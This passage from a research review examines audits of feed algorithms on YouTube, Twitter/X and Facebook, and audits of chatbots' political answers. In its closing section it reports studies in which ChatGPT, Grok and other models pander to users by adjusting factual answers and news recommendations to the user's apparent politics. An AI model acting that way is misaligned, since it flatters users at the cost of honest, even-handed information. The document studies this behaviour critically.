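By this definition, a recommender could moderate people's viewing and still make it more partisan than it would be without the recommender. In another invented example, a sidebar lists five far-right videos that score 0.20 and 25 other videos that score 0.02. A bot that picks at random will average 0.05, and a person who always picks a far-right video will average 0.20. By the study's formula, the gap of 0.15 counts as moderation. But if this person would otherwise have watched their subscriptions, which average 0.10, the sidebar has doubled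 the partisanship of their viewing by offering them far-right videos.

The experiment doesn't show that this happens, and the panel studies make it less likely to be the main explanation, since they found that many of the views of extreme videos came through subscriptions and outside links. But the experiment can't rule it out. Hosseinmardi acknowledged this problem in an interview with Analytics at Wharton (2024), saying that to see how people behave without algorithmic influence, researchers would need an environment that "could only be facilitated by these platforms themselves". So her team instead studied what YouTube would look like to users with no preferences of their own.

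Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, had earlier used a true no-recommender baseline in a toy simulation. With the recommender, simulated users consumed less extreme material on average than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue. This supports the view that recommenders have a moderating effect, but the baseline assumes that people without a recommender could choose from everything on the site. That is easy to arrange in a simulation with 600 items, but on YouTube they would have to find videos through search, subscriptions and links, and might never come across most of the extreme ones.

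Hosseinmardi and colleagues also assume a lot when they describe the gap between the bots as the user's intrinsic preference. At one point they call such preferences exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the system. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) list equating behaviour with preference among the common faults of this literature. They describe a loop in which what people watch changes what a platform shows them, which can change what they think and therefore what they watch next. Someone who has used YouTube for ten years may have acquired some of their tastes there. The bots start partway through that process, so the study counts any such taste as the user's own.

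The university's publicity went further than the study. The headline of Reissman and Gardiner's article, that YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalising people, is a claim about beliefs, which bots don't have. The study supports only the narrower claim that, in early 2023, heavy consumers of far-right videos on desktop computers watched more partisan material than they would have by clicking on what YouTube offered. This contradicts the idea that YouTube was pushing passive viewers toward the extremes.

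### Who and what the study covers

Far-right histories made up 1.12 percent of the sample, and centrist ones about 66 percent. (The 1.12 percent seems to be a share of the 12,969 histories with at least a minute of news. As a share of all 24,871, it would be about half that.) The researchers deliberately oversampled far-right histories to have enough to study, and weighted their analyses to correct for this. For most people, then, following recommendations led to viewing about as partisan as following their own choices. The large gaps occurred in a small group, and the largest are based on 17 histories. The main experiment included no moderately liberal or moderately conservative users.

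Hosseinmardi and colleagues discuss most of the study's other limits themselves. The panel covered only desktop computers, and they acknowledge that viewing on phones could be different. They also sped the bots up to make the study feasible. Each bot watched a video for half as long as the real person had, up to ten minutes, and went through several months of activity in two or three days. The researchers don't believe this changed how YouTube responded in any important way, but say they cannot rule it out.

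The bots also ran in early 2023, while the histories dated from the previous 15 months. The researchers say they know of no major change to YouTube's recommender in between, and they repeated each experiment to average out random variation. But repetition doesn't fully correct for the difference in dates. A control bot might have replayed videos from the 2022 midterm campaign while its counterfactual bots chose from YouTube's recommendations months after the vote. If political videos had become calmer by then, some of the gap between the bots would be due to the difference in dates.

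The researchers gave each video its channel's partisan score, so a conservative broadcaster's cooking segment counted as conservative. They got the channel scores from a model based on patterns of Reddit activity. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with existing lists of left- and right-wing channels, and agreed with crowd workers' judgments more than 80 percent of the time. About 20 percent of the videos had no score. The researchers dropped these from the main analysis and also ran a version with estimated scores. Missing scores would matter most if they were more common among recommended videos than among the ones people chose.

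The last limit is the period covered. The published abstract limits its conclusion to the time since YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, while an earlier version drew the conclusion about YouTube in general. YouTube claimed that the changes cut watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 percent. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* points out that there is little public evidence for the company's claims about them. If the claims are true, the early alarm about YouTube and the later moderating result could each be right about its own period. Nobody outside Google can check, because that would require running the old recommender again.

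### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication or a formal rebuttal. The nearest later studies test parts of the argument with other methods. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports an experiment in which real people used a website resembling YouTube, with recommendations that varied in how one-sided they were. Changing the recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on people's attitudes, but it did change which videos they watched, so recommendations matter even if people's preferences explain most of what they watch.

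In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) developed a related design for TikTok's phone app. They ran the app on simulated Android phones and trained each account to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account's viewing history to fresh accounts by imitating the data the app sends to TikTok, and checked that TikTok treated the copies alike. Some copies skipped videos on the topic, and others marked them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the topic's share of the feed. After 200 videos, half of these copies started watching videos on the topic again, and many soon had feeds full of them.

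That relapse is a reason for caution about YouTube's 30-video forgetting time. A recommender that has stopped showing a kind of video may still bring it back quickly, and none of the YouTube bots returned to far-right videos to test this. Kaplan and colleagues' method also gets around the desktop limit. But their accounts copied the history of another scripted account, so the method lacks the real people's viewing that made the YouTube study persuasive. Their topics also weren't political.

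### What the researchers needed

Hosseinmardi and colleagues did all of this without any inside access to YouTube. The histories were probably the hardest thing to get. Nielsen supplied about 351 million records of web visits, each with an address, a start time and a duration. A YouTube address contains the video's identifier, so the researchers could reconstruct what each person watched and for how long. But Nielsen's agreement with the University of Pennsylvania forbids sharing the data without the company's consent, so other researchers can't simply download the histories and rerun the experiment.

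They also needed accounts that YouTube would treat as human users. They created more than 150 Google accounts and reused them, clearing the watch history each time through YouTube's privacy settings. Haroon and colleagues had used logged-out browsers, but tests for the counterfactual-bot study showed that YouTube recommends differently to such browsers, and an interrupted session can erase the history stored in their cookies. YouTube could have ended the experiment by blocking the automated accounts, as TikTok did to other auditors.

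The third ingredient was YouTube's programming interface, which gave the researchers each video's channel, category, title and length, so they could match channels to the scores. The interface returned no data for less than 3.1 percent of the videos. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) says audits of YouTube multiplied mainly because its interface offered functions that no longer exist. This study may be less exposed to such changes than some, since its bots gathered recommendations by browsing the site and it used the interface for basic facts about videos. It still shows how much outside research can depend on a service that the audited company is free to change.

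Outsiders would need YouTube's cooperation to find out what people would watch without recommendations. The company could measure the effect of recommendations by turning them off for a randomly chosen set of users, called a holdout group. It could also use its logs to identify which views in a user's history began with a recommendation.

Replaying real users would be harder with a chatbot. A bot can rewatch a list of videos in order, whatever YouTube recommends along the way. In a conversation, each message responds to the last answer, so if the chatbot answers differently during the replay, the user's next recorded message may not make sense. The auditor would also need people willing to share their conversations, which are usually more private than a list of videos.

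## Randomised experiments on real users

Counterfactual bots could not show what people would watch or think without a platform's recommendations. Randomised experiments come closer. Researchers randomly assign real users to different versions of a feed, so any systematic difference between the groups comes from the feed. Because the platform owns the feed, some researchers have worked inside the company or in partnership with it. Others have used settings, browser extensions and imitation websites, which they could do without asking the company.

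### Twitter's own holdout group

When Twitter introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it left a random 1 percent of users worldwide on the old reverse chronological one. This holdout group included nearly two million daily active accounts by the time Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used it for their well-known study of politicians' tweets. They were mostly Twitter's own researchers. They compared the holdout group with a sample of 4 percent of the other accounts, and counted a user as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second:

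amplification = (share of personalised-feed users reached ÷ share of holdout users reached) − 1

At 0 percent, the two groups are equally likely to see a set of tweets. At 100 percent, users with the personalised feed are twice as likely to see it.

The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada (167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals) and Britain (176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour). Germany showed no significant difference. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to what people worried about radicalisation would have predicted.

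However, Huszár and colleagues found no association between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians who reach the same 10 percent of users in the chronological feed, and the algorithm raises each politician's reach to 15 percent. If the left-wing pair gain the same new users as each other, while the right-wing pair gain entirely different ones, the left-wing party's reach rises to 15 percent and the right-wing party's to 20 percent. The right-wing party then gets twice the amplification, even though the algorithm raised all four politicians' reach equally.

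The results for American news depended on whose partisanship ratings were used. With ratings from AllSides, a company that labels media bias, partisan sources got more amplification than centrist ones, and the right got slightly more than the left. With ratings from a competitor, Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left got relatively little amplification.

The main advantage of this holdout group is that its members had never had the personalised feed. That largely avoids Lum and Lazovich's problem of a chronological feed already full of accounts the ranking promoted, though members did see posts that other users had found through the ranking and retweeted. Huszár and colleagues think such spillovers probably made their figures understate the true effects. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm in the study is partly a product of the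 experiment. The comparison measured only reach, so it can't show whether anyone's opinions changed.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

To study opinions, academics partnered with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta researchers approached two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led an outside team that included 15 other academics. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) sets out the terms. The academics chose the questions and designs and had the final say over the text. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds, and could not censor findings.

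*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, in which Meta gave randomly chosen participants a chronological feed for three months around the election. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics, these participants saw 15.2 percent more political content on Facebook, 68.8 percent more content from untrustworthy sources and 43 percent fewer uncivil posts. They also spent less time on the platforms, but the change had no significant effect on their polarisation over issues, their hostility toward the other party or their political knowledge.

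So Facebook's algorithm showed people less political and untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did, but more uncivil content. Neither difference seems to have affected what people thought by the end of the experiment.

Two companion experiments had similar results. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023), Meta removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. This more than halved the share of political news they saw and reduced their knowledge of the news, but their attitudes did not detectably change. In the other, Meta showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, again with no measurable effect on attitudes. Stroud and Tucker suggested that three months may be too short to see an effect, that the platforms had already been around for many years, or that people get political information from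 many other places.

### Sixty-three changes to the control group

In these experiments, the treatment group had a chronological feed and the control group had whatever algorithm Facebook was running at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election to limit the spread of claims about voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so emergency rules were in force for much of it, which Guess and colleagues did not report.

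Bagchi and colleagues used a different dataset from Meta, which covers links shared at least 100 times. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in the period from election day to March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to 68.8 percent more in the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

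The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post by a user with at least two reports against them. The critics also acknowledge that a surge of election misinformation might have inflated their estimate. As a rough guide, if the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy content by 24 percent for the whole experiment, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 22 percent less of it than the chronological feed. The criticism therefore weakens the finding about untrustworthy content but doesn't overturn it. Its effect on the finding about attitudes is harder to judge. If the emergency rules made Facebook's algorithm unusually mild, the experiment is weaker evidence of how the algorithm affects people in an ordinary year.

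Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original researchers stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their paper had acknowledged a different algorithm might give different results. Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the experiment, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Meta had announced the measures publicly, but the project's outside observer told the editor that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

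Meta did not have to register changes to the system that academics were studying, although the academics had to register their plans before the experiment began. Bagchi and colleagues say the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. They worry that a company that knows when researchers are studying it could adjust its algorithm to look better. They offer no evidence that Meta did this, and the company had another obvious reason to make changes after a disputed election. But outsiders could not have ruled it out from the published record.

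### Independence by permission

The outside observer was Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded in *Science* that the work was rigorous and trustworthy but that the project should not be a model for others, a verdict he discussed in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission". Times Higher Education quotes the commentary as concluding that such independence "is not independent at all".

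Meta disagrees in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), which claims that the outside researchers had full operational and intellectual independence throughout. Wagner's account to Hendrix partly supports that claim, since the academics controlled the designs, the interpretation and the wording. His complaints are mostly about what happened before the analysis started.

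Some of the academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation. Meta let them switch off existing features, but did not let them try anything that might become a new way of running Facebook. The study also covered only the United States.

The academics also had limited access to data. Meta paid for the study, but they took no money from the company and declined to become temporary employees, which would have given them access to raw data on individual users. They could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but did not have the data on their own computers. One team asked for records of who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data after all, because another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell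 whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. Wagner acknowledged that there were innocent reasons for this, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish. Still, the first four papers led to many headlines clearing Facebook. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to research finding little evidence that the platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg's statement went beyond what the papers had found, and that hardly anyone had claimed social media was the only cause.

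### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's permission because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them the equivalent of $2.50 for keeping to it and completing a second survey. YouGov recruited the participants in July 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the second survey about seven weeks later.

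Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at random regardless of prior use, which gave them two experiments. In one, some chronological-feed users were switched to the algorithm, and in the other, some algorithmic-feed users were switched off it. In each case, the comparison group kept its original feed.

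| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Republican issues among top priorities (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
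| Negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. Switching it on shifted the combined opinion index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved the index by 0.017, which could easily be chance. The reported p-value implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. This excludes the shift of about −0.12 that would be expected if switching off reversed the effect of switching on, so a small sample does not alone explain the null result.

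Neither switch changed party identification or hostility toward the other party. The researchers think these are too deeply rooted to change in seven weeks, whereas views on current news shift more easily. Most of the shift in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample is too small to be sure.

Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 percent of the chronological feed to 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts rose by only about one percentage point. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent, and the share from political activists rose. The average post in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological one. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist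 quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), therefore suggests that the algorithm was promoting engaging posts, which happened to be conservative in that place and year. The experiment can't determine whether X's engineers intended the conservative lean, but its effect on readers is the same whether they did or not.

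### Why switching off can miss the effect

The explanation Gauthier and colleagues favour is that people keep following the activists they found through the algorithm, so those activists' posts appear in the chronological feed too. Some invented figures show what this does to an experiment:

| User's situation | Share of feed from activists |
|---|---|
| Has never had the algorithm | 10% |
| Has had the algorithm for years | 20% |
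| Has had it for years, then switches it off | 17% |

The algorithm's full effect is 10 percentage points. An experiment that switches the algorithm off compares the last two rows and finds an effect of 3 points, because the user still follows the same accounts. If opinions depend on how many activists people read, such an experiment could easily find no change in opinions, and the researchers might conclude that the algorithm has no political effect.

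The follow lists fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but not more liberal accounts. The researchers also looked at what each person would see in the chronological feed at the end of the experiment. That feed is unranked, so any difference must come from whom people follow. People who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would see 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those who had not. The same comparison at the start of the experiment had shown no difference. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change follow lists.

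The argument has two gaps. First, the researchers never switched the algorithm on for someone and then off again, so they infer that the follows persist based on data from different people, who had been using the algorithm before the study. Second, people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than other users. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who seek out a setting may also differ in ways that surveys don't record.

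Even so, this is a plausible explanation of why the Meta experiments found no effect on attitudes, since they mostly changed or removed something participants had lived with for years. The explanation is less clearly right for Facebook, where many of the people users follow are friends and relatives, and the algorithm has less influence on those choices. Gauthier and colleagues point to studies in which people gave up Facebook altogether, and so also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed. One from 2018 found that this reduced polarisation.

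The asymmetry also explains why Twitter's holdout group was so valuable. Its members had never had the personalised feed, and no later experiment could have created such a group from existing users. Similarly, if an AI developer wants anyone to be able to measure how an assistant's memory of past conversations affects users' politics, it has to leave some users without the feature from launch.

### Changing feeds from the browser

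Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds X offered. Browser extensions give researchers more options, because an extension can record or rearrange a page after the platform has sent it.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to collect two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten in the user's algorithmic feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets in a random order. Because the study did not assign users to a feed, it is a comparison within each person rather than an experiment like the one on X.

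The algorithm's tweets were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than those in the chronological feed, and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by the same amount. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. They also wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets people said they wanted. It was less partisan and less hostile, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Ranking tweets by what people say they want may therefore make their feed calmer but more one-sided.

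These are reactions to single tweets, recorded within minutes. They may not accumulate over time, since the later experiment on X found no change in hostility after seven weeks.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change participants' X feeds. When a participant opened X, the extension sent the feed to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for half of the participants. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra flagged posts. The changes lasted a week, in the summer of 2024.

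People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan hostility, but they measured the shifts the day after the experiment ended and don't know whether the effect lasts.

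This result need not conflict with the experiment on X, where hostility did not change, because the two tested different things. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm as it was, which changed the political mix by a few percentage points. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91 percent of one kind of post. Their result shows that such posts affect hostility and that a platform could reduce it, but not how much hostility X's own ranking causes.

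### Half an hour on an imitation YouTube

Researchers can also avoid the platform altogether. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with 8,883 people on an imitation of YouTube that used real YouTube videos and recommendations.

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage, and came back a week later to watch videos on the subject. After each video, the site offered four more. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. For others, two took each side. Participants could choose up to five videos, and sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole effect directly, by assigning people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme.

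The slanted recommendations did not detectably polarise anyone. But the first video, which the researchers assigned at random, did affect moderates' attitudes, so the surveys could detect a change.

The site's slanted version was much more one-sided than YouTube itself, which makes the null result more informative about the algorithm YouTube had before 2019. But the experiment lasted only half an hour and ended after five videos. If X's algorithm works mainly by changing whom people follow, this experiment could not have detected a similar effect, because participants had nobody to follow and no later sessions. The researchers say they can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

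### What independence and cooperation cost

| Study | Who controlled what people saw | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter | Nearly 2 million in the holdout group | Holdout since 2016 |
| Meta's reshares experiment | Meta, to a design by academics | About 23,000 | Three months |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Participants, through X's settings | 4,965 | Seven weeks |
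| Milli and colleagues | Twitter (the researchers only recorded) | 806 | One survey sitting |
| Piccardi and colleagues | The researchers, through an extension | 1,256 | One week |
| *Short-term exposure* | The researchers, on their own site | 8,883 | Up to 30 minutes |

The main drawback of working independently was small samples. The main result on X comes from the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, and its confidence interval runs from a very small effect to one nearly twice the estimate. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many people. Piccardi and colleagues started with more than 5,600 volunteers and finished with 1,256, in part because many were on a phone or using the wrong browser.

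Gauthier and colleagues also had to trust participants to stay on their assigned feed, whereas Meta could set a user's feed and know that it stayed set. When asked, 85 percent of participants said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check those who ran the extension, and found that 89 percent of them were on the right feed. This is reassuring, although people willing to install an extension are probably more conscientious than the rest.

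The independent experiments still depended partly on the platforms. The experiment on X relied on a setting that X could remove, and Milli and colleagues got their chronological tweets from Twitter's programming interface. Tucker and Allen (2025), in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, see extensions as one answer to platforms' reluctance to collaborate, but warn that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their study without their knowledge.

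Partnering with Meta let the academics work at scale and control the feed reliably, but Meta decided what they could change and what data they could hold, and it altered the control condition midway. The wider record doesn't support the conclusion that the company's involvement also produced the reassuring results. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm off, as Meta had done, they too found no effect on attitudes. The experiment on an imitation YouTube was independent of Google and also found no polarisation, while Twitter's in-house researchers published a finding that was awkward for their employer. Whether a study switched the algorithm on or off, and for how long, probably explains more of the disagreement than who funded it. In the partnership, Meta had limited these design choices before the academics collected any data.

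Both kinds of research share a limit that better access to individual users would not remove. A participant with a chronological feed still has friends with an algorithmic one, and still reads posts by people who write for the algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit individual-level outcomes but are a poor way to establish what causes society-wide polarisation. Testing that would require changing the feed for whole communities while leaving others as they were, which only the platform could do.

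## Audits of political answers from chatbots and AI browsers

Chatbots write answers for each user, usually in private conversations, so an auditor has to score those answers instead of a feed. An answer may lean left or right, and may also omit an argument, recommend a particular newspaper or decline to take a side. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that a newspaper with an editorial policy still has to print the same text for all its readers. A chatbot can treat each reader differently, without readers being able to see each other's answers.

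### Four possible baselines

Answers have no chronological version, so auditors need another baseline. There are four main candidates:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prior view | Is the answer more partisan than the person who asked? | Almost any answer is milder than a hardliner's view |
| A web search | Is the answer more partisan than what the user would have found? | Nobody knows which links the user would have opened |
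| The article being summarised | Is the summary more slanted than the original? | It only works when there is a single source text |
| The same chatbot without information about the user | Does the chatbot adapt its politics to the user? | The default answer may itself lean left or right |

Web search is probably the most relevant for people who have switched from Google to a chatbot, but none of the studies below used it. It is also becoming less distinct, because search engines now put AI summaries above the links. The primer *LLM Civic Discourse* cites a Pew Research finding that people click on links about half as often when they see a summary.

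For the fourth baseline, an auditor can turn off the chatbot's memory or ask the question again as a user it has no information about. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) took a similar approach, giving ChatGPT two political personas and a neutral one and varying its custom instructions and memory.

The first and fourth baselines can easily give opposite results. Suppose a user's view is *u* on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and a chatbot that would give a stranger a neutral answer of 0 moves a fraction *m* of the way toward the user:

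answer = m × u

If *u* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.4, the answer scores 0.32. The chatbot has a moderating effect compared with the user's own view, which is 0.48 more partisan than the answer, and an amplifying effect compared with the answer a stranger would get, which is 0.32 less partisan. Both effects occur for any *m* between 0 and 1. So two studies of the same chatbot can both be right if one finds that it pulls hardliners toward the centre and the other finds that it panders to them.

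### Evidence for a moderating effect

Burn-Murdoch tested Grok, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times analysis from March 2026. The data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, and the other three toward the centre-left. On average, all four moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics.

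No real users took part. In a critical article for UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch explains that language models played the users, half of them with instructions on what to believe. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion with fixed weights:

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Rosen-Birch objects that the evidence cited for the 20 percent comes from chatbots told to persuade people, so it is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The formula also builds in much of the result. It moves every user a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's answer, so it will moderate a hardliner whenever the answer is milder than the hardliner's view. The analysis did find that chatbots' answers tend to be milder than hardliners' opinions, which is useful to know, but Burn-Murdoch assumed the effect on opinions rather than measuring it.

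In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They could compare each summary with the article itself, which gave them a firmer baseline. Their software opened 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets in each browser and triggered the built-in summary, collecting 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.2 then scored the articles and summaries on a five-point scale from very left to very right.

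Averaged across the browsers, 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones got a less slanted summary, while 95 percent of neutral articles got a neutral one. In a typical browser, about 1,650 summaries were less slanted than their articles, and about 440 summaries of neutral articles were slanted. GPT-5.2's slant ratings matched those of human coders only 80 percent of the time, but random errors would have produced roughly as many apparent increases in slant as decreases, so the reduction is probably real. The summaries were also fairly accurate, as the source articles supported 83 percent of their sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent.

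The browsers treated the parties differently. They toned down 41 percent of pro-Republican articles but 23 percent of anti-Republican ones, which Xia and colleagues think may reflect differences in how journalists express praise and criticism. The sample had five times as many anti-Republican articles as pro-Republican ones, so a typical browser toned down criticism of Republicans in about 950 articles and praise in about 340. Either party could therefore complain of bias, depending on whether it looked at the percentages or the totals.

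Each summary came from a fresh conversation, so the browsers had no earlier exchange to adapt to. The study also covers only the summaries' content, and Xia and colleagues leave the question of how the summaries affect readers to future experiments.

Experiments show that a chatbot can moderate people's political opinions if someone instructs it to. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,035 American adults chatted with a bot. Participants whose bot argued against their most polarised view, on a subject such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, ended up with less extreme views than those whose bot discussed something non-political. If the bot also acknowledged their position and asked questions, they felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them.

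*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which GPT-4o, prompted to depolarise, reduced ideological polarisation among some participants. The effect was weaker but still present a month later. The control group talked to a "confirming" version of the model, so part of the difference may come from that version making people more partisan. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also compared chatbots that confirmed partisan expectations with chatbots that defied them, either by disagreeing with participants on their own side or by agreeing with participants on the other side.

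Commercial chatbots aren't normally instructed to argue against their users, so these experiments are evidence about what a developer could build, but they provide little evidence about existing products.

### Evidence that chatbots follow their users

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play users of five political identities, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. It played each identity in three tones, such as confrontational or curious, with 100 runs for each combination. The simulated users argued with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines without naming their ideology. A debate ended when the simulated user decided it had convinced the chatbot or never would. *AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

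That figure is less alarming than it sounds. The simulated user both argued with the chatbot and judged whether it agreed, and may have mistaken politeness for agreement. The opposing positions were also often compatible. For example, a chatbot with consistent views could agree with both a right-wing persona's argument that people have a right to question official medical claims and a liberal persona's argument that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety.

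The better evidence comes from questions that were the same for every persona. After the debates, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave the most conservative persona a clear "no" in about 60 to 70 percent of its answers, compared with over 85 percent for centrists and liberals. When it hedged, it typically mentioned "concerns" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. Its answers about the main cause of global warming and whether vaccines do more harm than good barely varied by persona.

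The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different personas. The most conservative persona received 52 percent of Grok's recommendations of right-wing outlets, and the most liberal persona received 60 percent of its recommendations of left-wing outlets. Without tailoring, each share would have been 20 percent. Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as upper bounds because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do.

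Two other audits from 2026 measured ideological mimicry, in which a chatbot shifts its answers toward the political views it infers the user holds. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with single questions on ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. One test changed only the politically loaded words, for example replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of question pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. Changing the premise of the question had a larger effect, but the models may have been responding partly to the claims in the new premise.

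Another test included a short biography of the user. On a five-point scale, answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for the open-weight models. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

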